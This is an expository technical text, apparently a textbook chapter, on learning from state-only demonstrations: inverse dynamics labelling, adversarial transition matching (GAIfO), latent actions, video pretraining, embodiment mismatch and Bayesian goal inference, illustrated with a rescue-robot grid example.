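The disagreement is zero at z = 1 because different actions then always lead to different squares. Only one term in the denominator of the inverse dynamics formula is above zero, and it equals the numerator, so the formula gives the action taken a probability of 1, whatever the policy. Yang and colleagues state this result for worlds in which every action has one outcome and every transition has one possible action. The disagreement would also be zero with random outcomes, as long as different actions never led to the same square. For example, if people sometimes slipped and moved two squares in the chosen direction instead of one, only one action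 could still lead to each landing square.

Conversely, even in a world without randomness, the states can fail to reveal the actions. Yang and colleagues built a grid in which an agent could reach the next square in several ways, such as walking or jumping. When there was only one way to make each move, GAIL and a state-only version of it earned the same reward. As the researchers added more ways, both earned less and the gap between them widened. Whether such a gap matters depends on the task. If jumping is no more tiring or dangerous than walking, a robot can confuse the two and still reach its goal.

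The theorem also requires the learner and demonstrator to have the same transition model, which is a strong assumption in practice. Burnwal and colleagues note that even two robots of the same make can differ because of a mechanical fault, a low battery, a heavier load or a slippery floor. A robot on tracks may never slip where a person working with it often does. To label the person's actions, the robot needs a model of how the person moves, and its own experience of the same floor could mislead it.

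### Working out forces from movement

Yang and colleagues expected the disagreement to be above zero in most real tasks, which they considered too complex for every transition to have a single cause. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, argue that for most ordinary robots it is nearly zero. They start from the standard equation of motion for a robot with joints:

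M(x)ẍ + C(x, ẋ)ẋ + G(x) = u

Here x stands for the positions of the joints, ẋ for their velocities and ẍ for their accelerations. M is the inertia matrix, C accounts for forces that depend on velocity, and G for gravity. The action u is the set of forces or torques at the joints.

If the record contains positions and velocities, dividing the change in velocity between two successive states by the time between them gives the acceleration. The equation then gives a single value of u, because a different torque would have produced a different velocity. For example, suppose a single joint has an inertia of 2 kg m² and speeds up from rest to 0.1 radians per second in 0.02 seconds. Its acceleration is 5 radians per second squared, so the torque must have been about 10 newton metres, plus whatever was needed to hold the arm up.

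The argument depends on several conditions:

- The learner and the demonstrator have the same dynamics.
- The state includes the position and velocity of every joint.
- The actions are the forces or torques at the joints.
- The inertia matrix is invertible, so that different forces produce different accelerations.
- The time step is short enough for velocity and acceleration to stay roughly constant within it.

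Cheng and colleagues extend the result to robots with some randomness, provided that the randomness shifts the next state only slightly and the policy varies smoothly with the action. Only a narrow range of forces could then have produced each transition. A smooth policy gives all the forces in that range nearly the same probability, so the policy almost cancels out of the inverse dynamics formula. The extension doesn't help at the junction, where the person heading north chooses north far more often than east, and a slip can make either choice look like the other. With forces too, a demonstrator who applies almost the same force every time in a given state has a sharply peaked policy, so the randomness has to be even smaller.

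Cheng and colleagues present their requirement as much weaker than that of Yang and colleagues. The difference is smaller than they suggest, because the earlier proof already required only one result per action and one action per transition. They add a reason to expect that many robots come close to meeting the requirement.

States reveal people's actions less reliably. If the actions are muscle commands, the states can miss some of them, because two opposing muscles can tense together without moving the joint. The equation above also has no term for contact with objects. Someone holding a cup can squeeze it harder without moving anything, so the positions and velocities don't reveal the grip force.

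The two groups got conflicting results. Both trained GAIL and its state-only version on simulated robots and measured the average total reward. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, Yang and colleagues report 3,250 for GAIL and 1,021 for the state-only version, while Cheng and colleagues report 3,230 and 3,252. Yang and colleagues found their largest gap on Ant, a four-legged robot, where GAIL scored 5,509 and the state-only version −1,415. Cheng and colleagues found no such gap even on Humanoid, which has 17 action dimensions, where GAIL scored 4,765 and the state-only version 4,897.

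The Hopper results suggest that the earlier gap came largely from training difficulties rather than missing information. Yang and colleagues themselves say that their simulated tasks had no randomness. Cheng and colleagues also found that both algorithms did much worse without input normalisation, which rescales the inputs to a common range. Leaving it out opened a large gap between the algorithms on a two-legged robot. However, the evidence from Cheng and colleagues is incomplete. They did not test Ant, and both algorithms reached only about two thirds of the demonstrator's reward on HalfCheetah, so their equal scores there partly reflect a shared failure to match the demonstrator.

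### An unknown transition model

If the observer knows the transition model, it can sometimes recover a person's habits even when single steps remain ambiguous. Suppose the robot knows that z is 0.55 and has watched a great many people cross the rubble on the way to B. They moved north 49% of the time, east and west 23% each, and south 5%. Only one set of choices produces these frequencies with that z: 85% north and 5% for each other direction. The robot can put this policy into the inverse dynamics formula and get the correct probabilities for each step. (The calculation breaks down at z = 0.5, because half of all moves then go north or south whatever people choose.)

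A robot that doesn't know z can't do this, because the same frequencies would arise if nobody slipped and people chose north 49% of the time. No amount of data of this kind would show which explanation is right.

*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) proves that this problem is general. State-only data from one demonstrator can't separate choice from chance if the transition model is unknown. The proof uses a situation with two equally likely next states. Each of two actions might always lead to a different state, with the person picking each action half the time. Or the first action might lead to the first state three quarters of the time, while the second action does so a quarter of the time. If the person again picks each action half the time, the first state still follows half the time.

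Schur's everyday example is a video of a television whose channel keeps changing. The video looks the same whether the set is faulty or someone outside the picture has a remote control.

Watching several viewers can help. If the channel changes equally often whoever is watching, the likely cause is the television. If it changes more often for some viewers than for others, the viewers must be doing something. In Schur's model, the record includes the identity e of the demonstrator, and the frequencies of the next states are

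P(s′ | s, e) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) π_e(a | s)

where the sum runs over the unseen actions a. The transition model is the same for everyone, and only the policy π_e differs. Identity may affect the next state only through the action, so the model wouldn't fit a rescue team in which some people slip more than others. The observer must also know how many actions there are.

Many combinations of transition models and policies can fit the same frequencies. Schur chooses the combination in which the effects of the actions differ as little as possible, measured by the volume that their next-state probabilities span. He proves that this choice is correct if three conditions hold in every state:

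- There are at least as many demonstrators as actions, and at least as many possible states as actions.
- The effects of the actions are linearly independent, so that no action's effect is a mixture of the others.
- The demonstrators' policies are *sufficiently scattered*, which means that they differ widely enough in how often they take each action.

The third condition is strict because it implies that every action has at least one demonstrator who never takes it. With only two actions, one demonstrator must always take the first and another must always take the second.

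Suppose that pressing the remote changes the channel 90% of the time, and that the faulty set changes it 10% of the time when nobody presses. If one viewer always presses and another never does, the channel changes at rates of 90% and 10%, and the method correctly treats these as the effects of pressing and not pressing. If the viewers instead press 75% and 25% of the time, the observed rates are 70% and 30%. The method would treat those as the effects and underestimate how reliable the remote is.

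The human model at the junction violates the condition too. With a rationality rate of 0.8, everyone picks every direction at least 5% of the time, wherever they are heading. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the right answer for people who make random mistakes, although it may hold approximately if the mistakes are rare.

Even when all the conditions hold, the method recovers the actions only up to relabelling. It can find two actions with different effects on the television, but it can't tell which of them is "press the button". If the effects change smoothly across a connected space of states, the same labels apply everywhere, so a few recorded actions are enough to identify them. On a grid of separate squares, the labels could be swapped from one square to the next, so the observer may need some recorded actions for each square.

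Missing actions are easier to infer in a world without randomness, because any variation in what follows a state must come from the person's choices. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, studies methods that learn from video by giving each change between frames one of a limited number of labels. He proves that, with unlimited data, the labels can match the real actions up to relabelling, even without the demonstrators' identities. The proof requires that different actions always have different effects, and that those effects vary continuously with the state. It also requires that the states in which people take each action form one connected region, and that the regions for any two actions overlap. If an action's region were not connected, a label could mean "left" in one part of the space and "right" in another.

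The result also requires a demonstrator who sometimes acts differently in the same situation. If a person always turns left at a certain point, a model can predict the next frame without an action label, so learning a label for turning left would not improve its predictions. A perfectly consistent expert is therefore the worst demonstrator for discovering the actions, though a good one for behaviour cloning.

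### Decisions between recorded states

An observer who looks too rarely cannot always recover the actions, even with a known transition model that has no randomness. Suppose the robot at the junction sees its colleague only after every second move. If the colleague has moved one square east and one square north, they may have gone east or north first. If they are back where they started, they may have gone in any of the four directions and returned.

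Researchers can deal with such gaps, as Ziebart and colleagues did when they recovered taxi drivers' turns from GPS positions. The companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), reports that the receivers logged a position roughly every 6 to 10 seconds while the taxi was moving. At 30 miles per hour, a taxi covers about 80 to 130 metres in that time, so it can pass a junction between recordings.

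The particle filter filled the gaps by simulating vehicles that moved along the road network and changed speed as real traffic does. This produced an unbroken sequence of road segments for each trip, and therefore a complete list of turns.

Defining actions as turns helped the researchers. The drivers' positions would not have revealed how hard they pressed the pedals, but a model of route preferences doesn't require that information. The rescue robot can likewise define its colleague's actions as choices of corridor. Footsteps may be ambiguous on the rubble, but the choice of corridor is obvious a few seconds later.

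The recovered actions were good enough to support accurate predictions. Given the destination, the companion paper's model correctly predicted 93.2% of 55,725 decisions at junctions with more than one option. A model based on the last few road segments was right 86.2% of the time at best, and random guessing 46.4%. For whole routes, Ziebart and colleagues' predictions matched 82.6% of the distance, and 61.0% of trips matched over at least 90% of their length. Predicting the route with the shortest estimated travel time gave 72.5% and 44.0%.

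These figures are higher than the 78.8% and 53.0% in the first paper, but the companion model also used the time of day, the day of the week and live traffic reports, and it trained on 80% of the routes instead of 20%. When the researchers tested the additional information separately for predicting turns, it raised accuracy from 91.0% to 93.2%.

The test routes came from the same fitting procedure as the training routes, so the scores measure agreement with reconstructed turns. An error in the reconstruction could count against a correct prediction or in favour of a wrong one. The researchers also had to guess from periods of low speed where one trip ended and the next began, but a taxi dropping off a passenger can look just like one waiting at a long red light.

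## Learning a policy from states alone

The taxi researchers could reconstruct the drivers' turns because they had a map of every road a taxi could take. A rescue robot that has to take over its colleague's search needs a policy, but it may have no comparable model of what its colleague's actions do. Researchers have developed three ways to get a policy from a state-only record:

- label each recorded step with the action that probably caused it, then clone the labelled record
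- practise until the robot's own movements resemble the recorded ones
- sort the recorded steps into types, then find out which of the robot's controls produces each type

### Labelling the steps

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, describe the labelling method. It has four steps, and the learner can complete the first two before anyone demonstrates anything:

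1. The learner takes random actions and records each state, action and next state.
2. It trains an inverse dynamics model to predict the action from the two states.
3. The model labels each step of the demonstration with the most likely action.
4. Behaviour cloning fits a policy to the labelled pairs.

The inverse dynamics model doesn't depend on the task, so the learner can reuse it for many different demonstrations. Torabi and colleagues therefore give the model only the part of the state that describes the learner's body. For example, when a simulated arm reaches for a target, the model receives the state of the arm but not the position of the target, which doesn't affect how the motors move the arm.

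The random phase took 1,000 actions for balancing a pole on a cart, 5,000 for the arm and 500,000 for Ant, the simulated four-legged robot. After that, the learner could clone a demonstration without further practice. GAIL, which was given the demonstrator's actions, needed at least 40 times as many interactions to perform as well. The cloned policies balanced the pole as well as the demonstrator and came close to GAIL on Ant, but did worse than GAIL at driving a car up a hill.

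Random actions teach a learner little about skilled movement. A four-legged robot, such as the simulated Ant, seldom runs when it moves its joints at random, so its inverse dynamics model has little data for inferring which actions a running demonstrator took. Torabi and colleagues therefore add an optional loop in which the learner tries out its cloned policy, adds the new experience to its data, and retrains the inverse dynamics model and the policy. With five demonstrations on Ant, the loop took between 600,000 and 3.4 million further interactions, depending on the setting.

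The loop can't correct every kind of wrong label. On the loose rubble, where z is 0.55, wrong labels taught the robot to choose north 49% of the time and east 23%, instead of 85% and 5%. Suppose it now follows this policy and retrains its inverse dynamics model on the results. Two causes of a step east have these weights:

- chose east and succeeded: 0.55 × 0.23 = 0.127
- chose north and slipped: 0.225 × 0.49 = 0.110

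"East" is still the more likely label, so the clone chooses north only 49% of the time, however often the robot repeats the loop. Drawing labels in proportion to their probabilities would work better. If the robot also retrained on only its latest experience each time, the share of north would rise from 37% after the first round to 65% after the fifth, and keep moving towards 85%.

### Labelling video at scale

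A learner that can't explore well enough can train its inverse dynamics model on people's experience instead. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid contractors to play the building game Minecraft while software logged their key presses and mouse movements. Their best inverse dynamics model, trained on 1,962 hours of this play, predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movements on recordings it had not seen. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, filtered from 270,000, and then trained a policy on the labelled video by behavioral cloning.

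A small amount of logged play was enough because an inverse dynamics model uses frames from both before and after an action. If a menu opens in the next frame, the player almost certainly pressed the key that opens it. The clone gets only earlier frames, so it has to predict what the player will decide to do. The inverse dynamics model needed roughly a hundredth as much data as a clone trained on the same recordings. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues later found that labels from a model trained on only 100 hours were about as useful as labels from models trained on more data. They put the cost of the required contractor data at about $2,000.

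The clone learned to chop down trees and turn the wood into planks, but it rarely got much further. In an hour of play, it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, which players need for most tools, while the contractors made 5.44. Further cloning on recordings of contractors building houses taught it to make wooden and stone tools. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The resulting agent made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for human players with the same goal. In 2022, it became the first program to make diamond tools in Minecraft. An agent trained by reinforcement learning without the video training earned almost no reward.

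The players in the videos and the clone both used a mouse and keyboard, so the researchers didn't have to translate between two sets of controls. The same is true of computer tutorials. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Watch and Learn*, wrote a program that clicked, scrolled and typed on live web pages to collect more than 600,000 transitions with known actions. They trained an inverse dynamics model on these transitions and used it to label the actions in 53,125 YouTube tutorials covering 69 applications.

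The model correctly predicted both the type of action and its details, such as the position of a click, in 91.7% of tests, compared with 72.3% for TongUI, an existing labelling system. The tests used transitions from the same automated browsing as the training data, so accuracy may be lower on tutorials for desktop software.

Song and colleagues then trained two small models on the tutorials, once with each set of labels. Qwen 2.5-VL is a general model for text and images, while UI-TARS-1.5 had already been trained to use computers. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 tasks on Ubuntu, and on WindowsAgentArena, a similar test for Windows.

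| Model and test | No tutorials | TongUI labels | Inverse dynamics labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-VL, OSWorld-Verified | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, OSWorld-Verified | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |

The less accurate labels helped the model that could barely use a computer, but harmed the one that already could.

Another experiment tested whether adding action labels to the frames helps. The researchers showed tutorials to three larger models as examples, without training them. Frames alone didn't improve any model's success rate, while frames with action labels raised it by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because the gain is only two to four more successes on 369 tasks.

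*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to extract 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos. The system first detects when an action happened and what type it was, then fills in details such as the text typed. The detector learned from 154 hours of screen recordings with logged actions. On held-out recordings, it found 76% of clicks but only 8% of key presses. Key presses often leave little trace on the screen, and some, such as a keyboard shortcut for copying text, may change nothing visible.

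On unseen tutorials, the detector found about 70% of actions, and human reviewers judged 66% of a sample of 500 detailed labels correct. Multiplying these rates suggests that fewer than half of the actions in the videos were included in the training data with correct details. Training on this data still raised success on OSWorld-Verified from 9.3% to 15.8%, or to 13.3% with half the video data.

The noise may have done less harm in Lu and colleagues' work than in Song and colleagues' because Lu's group trained on the videos first and then on clean recordings annotated by people. Both groups tested small models in 2025, so their scores are better evidence of what the labels add than of how well AI agents use computers today.

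### Matching the transitions

A learner can also imitate without labelling any actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) introduces GAIfO, which trains the learner in the same way as GAIL but gives the classifier pairs of successive states instead of state-action pairs. The classifier, or discriminator, outputs a number D(s, s′) for each transition. If the demonstrator's transitions are labelled 1, each of the learner's transitions receives a reward of −log(1 − D(s, s′)), and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

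A transition that the classifier scores at 0.9 receives a reward of 2.3, while one scored at 0.1 receives 0.1. Reinforcement learning needs the learner's actions, which are always available, but not the demonstrator's.

On the rubble, this method can succeed where labelling fails. Suppose the robot slips exactly as often as the people it watched. To move north on 49% of its steps and east on 23%, as they did, it has to choose north 85% of the time. With enough practice it can find this policy without knowing z, because the classifier's input includes the effects of the robot's own slips. A tracked robot that never slips would instead learn to choose east 23% of the time, because it would copy the people's slips along with their intended moves.

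The classifier needs pairs of states because single states don't show direction. A guard who walks clockwise round a building visits the same places as often as one who walks anticlockwise. Yang and colleagues tested a version of GAIfO whose classifier received only one state at a time. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the average total reward fell from 3,955 to 2,897.

The same experiments included GAIL, which had the demonstrator's actions, and the labelling method. Average total rewards on four of the tasks were:

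| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL (with actions) | GAIfO | Labelling and cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 200 | 200 | 198 | 200 |
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 25 |
| Double pendulum | 9,319 | 9,175 | 4,241 | 80 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,989 | 6,279 | 3,955 | 4,557 |

Not seeing the actions made little difference to GAIfO's performance on the two easier tasks but a large difference on the harder ones. The double pendulum result varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 4,500.

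The table probably overstates how much the missing actions matter. In Torabi and colleagues' own experiments with a double pendulum, both methods that learn without actions performed very well, and GAIfO came close to the demonstrator. Training details may explain much of the gap, as with the conflicting results on Hopper.

The groups agree more closely that labelling and cloning is weak on robots that have to keep their balance. Torabi and colleagues found that it performed poorly on Hopper and a two-legged walker. They think the clone strays from the demonstration while still trying to stand, so it never starts to hop or walk. GAIfO, like GAIL, avoids this problem by letting the learner practise.

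GAIfO can also learn from images. A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so the researchers gave the policy four consecutive frames and the classifier three. The learners performed much worse than the demonstrator, which had used exact positions and velocities. But they did about as well as a learner trained on the same images with the true reward, so the gap may come from the images rather than the imitation method.

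The main drawback, as with GAIL, is that the learner has to practice in the environment. It must train again for every new task, and most of its early attempts fail. The rescue robot would therefore have to train in a simulator, and someone would have to build that simulator with an accurate enough transition model.

The classifier can also rely on a difference that is irrelevant to the task. If the demonstrator wears a red helmet and the robot doesn't, the classifier can separate their images by colour alone. The reward then contains very little information about how the robot should move.

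### Latent actions

*Latent action* methods are designed for learners that have a lot of video, very few logged actions and no good simulator. A latent action labels a type of change between states without indicating which control produces it. In *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018), the learner forms a first guess at the policy without knowing the real actions, by estimating from recorded states how likely each latent action is in each state. It then uses a limited number of interactions to match the latent actions to real ones.

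A common design uses two neural networks. The first takes a state and the next state, and outputs a label z. The second takes only the first state and z, and predicts the next state. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error, so z gradually comes to describe what can't be predicted from the first state alone.

This works only if z is a *bottleneck*, meaning it can carry very little information. If z could hold a whole image, the first network could copy the next frame into it. The prediction would be perfect, but the label would not usefully describe the action. Designers therefore allow only a small number of labels. On a grid where people move in four directions, four labels can describe every move from a known square. With two labels, different directions would have to share one, and with 40, the same direction could have several.

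Once the labels exist, the designer trains a policy to predict the label from the current state. The robot then tries each of its controls a few times and records which label the resulting change receives. If driving north always produces label 3, the robot drives north whenever the policy chooses label 3. A few logged actions are enough if each label matches the same control in every state.

The labels describe what happened, including accidents, so someone who chooses north on the rubble and slips east receives the same label as someone who chooses east. A latent policy learned from people heading north would therefore choose north 49% of the time, like the clone trained on wrong labels.

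Video has another problem, because people are rarely the only things that move. Suppose a camera films someone who steps left or right equally often, which changes 200 pixels. A truck drives past in half of the frames, regardless of what the person does, and changes 5,000 pixels. Each changed pixel is either 0 or 1, and z has only two possible values. Without a label, the best prediction for each of these pixels is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. The person then contributes 200 × 0.25 = 50 to the total error, and the truck contributes 5,000 × 0.25 = 1,250.

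Using z to record the person's direction reduces the error by 50, while using it to record the truck reduces the error by 1,250. Training will therefore use z for the truck, and the robot will learn a policy that predicts when trucks drive past. With four labels, z can record both, but then stepping left has one label with the truck and another without it. The robot needs logged examples of each, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional thing that moves independently.

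Lachapelle's proof that labels can match real actions doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that, from a given state, only the person's choice changes what happens next. A designer can get closer to this condition by recording the person's position instead of the whole image, or by cropping the image around the person. The designer can also use the few logged actions while the model is learning the labels, so that training penalises labels that don't match any control.

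### Learning from a different body

Most robots can't copy a person's movements as directly as a program can copy mouse clicks. Burnwal and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mismatch between demonstrator and learner. The two may have the same states but respond differently to the same action, as a heavily loaded robot and an empty one would. Or they may have different states and actions, like a human hand and a gripper.

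One way to deal with the second kind is to edit the recording. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) presents a method that turns a video of a person into a video of a robot doing the same task. An inverse dynamics model then labels the new video with robot actions. The model was trained on recordings of people operating the robot remotely, but seven of the benchmark's eleven real-world tasks had only human video. Because the model located the robot's wrist less accurately than a separate reconstruction of the human hand did, the researchers used the reconstruction to correct its wrist predictions and kept its predictions for the finger joints.

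Some systems generate the whole video, so there is no demonstrator. *VeriTouch* (2026) describes one called DreamGen, which adapts a video model to a particular robot and generates clips from a starting image and an instruction. An inverse dynamics model or a latent action model then labels the clips with actions. Generated clips can show movements that no robot could make, so another system, EVA, trains its video generator with rewards for smooth actions within limits on speed and acceleration. *VeriTouch* adds simulated touch to the generated images and screens both before labelling them, which could help with tasks where the images don't show how hard the robot is gripping.

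A robot may be too slow to copy a person's movement, even if the images are translated perfectly. If a person reaches for a cup at twice the robot's top speed, no robot action can match the movement, so there is no correct action label for it. *Feasibility-aware* methods estimate how well the robot could reproduce each movement and give less weight to those it couldn't.

Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, apply this idea to labelling and cloning. A person holds a device shaped like the robot's gripper and performs the task by hand, while cameras track the device. Beforehand, the robot has followed random paths to learn two models. The inverse dynamics model guesses which action would produce each movement of the device, and a forward model predicts where that action would really take the robot. The feasibility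 of a step is the average of

exp(−|predicted − demonstrated| / σ)

over three coordinates of position and three of orientation, where σ sets how quickly the score falls as the error grows. A step that the robot can reproduce exactly scores 1. Because the score is an average, a step that is impossible in one of the six coordinates but perfect in the others still scores about 0.83, so a cut-off has to be fairly high to exclude it.

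The researchers use the score to train the demonstrator as well as the robot. The handle vibrates when a movement exceeds the robot's limits, and afterwards a coloured display shows which parts of the movement were infeasible. In experiments with 15 participants and two tasks, the method raised imitation performance to more than 3.2 times the level reached without feedback. The method requires a cooperative demonstrator, so it wouldn't work for a rescuer who is too busy to repeat a movement for the robot.

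*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) adapts GAIfO instead. Its method needs neither a model of the robot's dynamics nor feedback to the demonstrator. While the robot practises, a neural network learns to compress and reconstruct the robot's own transitions. The network reconstructs unfamiliar kinds of movement less accurately than familiar ones, so the method treats a demonstrated transition with a large reconstruction error as infeasible and gives it less weight when training the classifier.

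The test used a four-legged robot that had to walk to an object and pick it up with a gripper. People gave 30 demonstrations, deliberately including fast reaches and steep tilts that the robot would struggle to copy. The robot already had a walking controller and trained in a simulator. In the real world, it succeeded in 30 of 40 trials, compared with 6 of 40 for ordinary GAIfO. The difference would probably be smaller with demonstrations that were easier to copy.

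This method can fail to distinguish a movement the robot has never tried from one it could never make. In a simple simulated task, the average weight of feasible demonstrations rose from 0.14 after 100 rounds of training to 0.92 after 3,000. Part of this rise occurs because the method gradually relaxes its threshold during training. The average weight of infeasible demonstrations also rose, from 0.02 to 0.14.

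Another way to handle mismatched speeds is to compare how often the robot and demonstrator visit each state, rather than the transitions between states. Burnwal and colleagues describe several methods of this kind. A slow robot can pass through the same places as a fast person, but in smaller steps. However, because the method ignores transitions, the robot could also circle the building in the wrong direction without losing any reward.

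### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the designer can add to the recorded states.

| Method | What it needs besides the demonstrations | Practice for each new task | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling and cloning | Logged actions from the learner, or from someone with the same controls | None, or an optional loop | Wrong labels for unfamiliar steps, and errors that compound |
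| Matching transitions | An environment or simulator in which failure is safe | A great deal | Unstable training, or a classifier that notices an irrelevant difference |
| Latent actions | Varied recordings and a few logged actions | A little, to match labels to controls | Labels that follow the background |

Labelling is the natural first choice when actions are easy to log, as they are on a computer. For a robot that has to balance, a good simulator makes matching transitions more attractive, because the robot can learn to recover from its own mistakes. Latent actions are worth trying when there is far more video than anyone could label accurately. A difference between the demonstrator's body and the learner's affects all three methods, so a designer who expects one should also plan to estimate feasibility.

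None of these methods estimates what the person wants. A cloned policy gives the probability of each action, and a latent policy gives the probability of each label. GAIfO uses a reward during training, but the reward measures how much a transition resembles the demonstrator's. As with GAIL, this reward carries no information once training has fully succeeded.

The larger projects had to get goals from somewhere else. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues could not ask their cloned model to perform a particular task, so they wrote a reward for the diamond pickaxe themselves. Lu and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 write a reason for each step in their computer tutorials, using the action, the screen before and after it, and up to a minute of the presenter's speech on either side.

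Suppose a rescue robot's colleague doesn't explain what they are doing during a search. If the robot has learned to copy people who went east at the junction, it will go east too, but it can't use that policy to infer whether its colleague is going to treat someone or evacuate a building.

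## Inferring a person's goal from states alone

To avoid duplicating its colleague's work, the rescue robot only has to know which task the colleague has chosen. Lin et al. developed a method that estimates this from the colleague's states, without trying to recover the missing actions. For each goal, the method calculates how probable each observed step would be, allowing for every action that could have caused the step.

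### The update

The designer does most of the work before the rescue begins:

1. List the possible goals and the state in which each one counts as finished.
2. For each goal, solve the planning problem of a person who has only that task left. The solution gives the best action in every state.
3. Choose a human model, which turns the best action into a probability π_g(a | s) for every action a of a person with goal g.
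4. Give each goal a prior probability, such as 1/N each for N goals.

When the person moves from state s to state s′, the robot updates the probability of every goal:

new P(g) ∝ old P(g) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) π_g(a | s)

The sum runs over all actions a, and the robot then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. An action that can't lead to s′ adds zero to the sum. The policy π_g(a | s) is the probability that a person with goal g would choose action a in state s. Multiplying the two gives the probability that the person chose a and ended up in s′, and summing over all actions gives the probability that they ended up in s′ whichever action they chose.

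With the joystick log, the transition probabilities cancelled. Here they stay in the calculation because each goal weights them differently.

The old probabilities already contain the evidence from earlier steps, so the robot needs to store only those and the latest state. This works because the human model does not depend on the person's earlier path.

### One step east

At the junction, goal A is due east and goal B is due north. The robot starts from even odds and sees the person move one square east. With z at 0.95 and q at 0.8, the sum has these terms:

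| Direction chosen | Probability that it leads east | Product if heading for A | Product if heading for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.8075 | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 |
| North | 0.025 | 0.025 × 0.05 = 0.00125 | 0.025 × 0.85 = 0.02125 |
| South | 0.025 | 0.025 × 0.05 = 0.00125 | 0.025 × 0.05 = 0.00125 |
| West | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.81 | 0.07 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.81/0.07, or about 11.6, so the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.81/0.88, or 0.92. A recorded "east" would have given a ratio of 17 and a probability of 0.94. The difference depends on how often people slip:

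| What the robot has | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Ratio | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, z = 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 17 | 0.94 |
| States, z = 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 11.6 | 0.92 |
| States, z = 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 2.1 | 0.68 |

If a person never slips while walking, the states are as informative about their goal as a record of their actions. Losing the actions removes very little evidence on a dry floor, but most of it on loose rubble.

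A robot that labelled the step "east" and treated the label as a recorded action would arrive at 0.94 on any surface. That is much too high on the rubble, where 32% of people who make this step are heading for B. Averaging over the possible actions avoids the error.

It also lets the robot learn from accidents. Suppose the person on the rubble moves south, which takes them away from B and no closer to A. Someone heading for A does this with probability 0.23, mostly by choosing east and slipping sideways. For someone heading for B, the probability is only 0.05, because a person who chooses north never slips backwards in this model. The probability that the person is heading for A therefore rises to 0.82, higher than after a step east. This inference depends on the assumption about slipping. If people sometimes slide backwards, a step south is weaker evidence for A.

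The robot can make up for missing actions by watching for longer. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a convenient measure of evidence because it adds up from step to step. By this measure, on the dry floor, an average step by someone heading for A provides about four fifths as much evidence as a recorded joystick command, and on the rubble it provides about a fifth as much. Five steps on the rubble therefore provide about as much evidence as one command, as long as the person keeps the same goal and the two goals still call for different directions.

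### Finished tasks and computing cost

In Lin and colleagues' method, the row of digits in the state tracks which tasks are finished. Once a task is finished, the robot sets the probability that it is the partner's goal to zero and rescales the probabilities of the other tasks. The method assumes that both partners immediately know when a task is finished, even though they don't otherwise communicate. In a real building, the robot would need some way to find out, such as a radio signal from its partner.

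Rescaling can give odd results when the colleague finishes a task. Suppose the colleague walks up to a patient, and the robot gives treatment a probability of 0.96, evacuation 0.03 and searching 0.01. Once the treatment is finished, rescaling the other two probabilities gives evacuation 0.75 and searching 0.25. But these probabilities are based on the colleague's walk towards the patient, which is weak evidence of where the colleague will go next.

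In their 2025 paper, Lin and colleagues start afresh whenever the human finishes a task. The robot simulates the human model many times from the current position and counts which task each simulated person finishes next. With n tasks left, the new probability of a task is

α × (share of simulations that finish it next) + (1 − α)/n

The *high-level rationality rate* α describes how sensibly the person chooses between tasks, and q describes how sensibly they choose each step. If 80% of the simulated people finish the search next and α is 0.5, the probability of searching is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5/2 = 0.65 and the probability of evacuation is 0.35.

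The updates take little computation. The 2024 maze has five tasks and four directions, so the robot adds up at most 20 products per step. Planning takes longer because the designer needs a solution for every goal. An exact algorithm can handle a maze of 32 squares, but a large or continuous environment may need reinforcement learning for each goal. The robot can do this planning in advance, but if a ceiling collapses and blocks a corridor, the best routes change and it has to plan again.

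Simulating the next task requires more planning because the best action depends on which tasks the person has left. The 2025 maze has nine tasks, so each of its 64 squares has 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of finished and unfinished tasks.

Inference also takes more computation if the robot can't see the person's state clearly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) addresses this problem with a model in which the person makes partial plans as they go. Exact inference would require summing over every possible combination of states, actions and plans, which is intractable. The paper's algorithm instead keeps a sample of guesses, each pairing a goal with a plan, and gives more weight to those that fit the latest observations. The particle filter that placed Pittsburgh's taxis on the road map worked similarly.

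### What the designer has to supply

The method needs no recorded actions or demonstrations, and a single step may be enough to favour one goal. But the designer has to supply the list of goals, the transition model and the human model. The posterior, which Lin and colleagues describe as exact, is exact only if these three inputs are correct.

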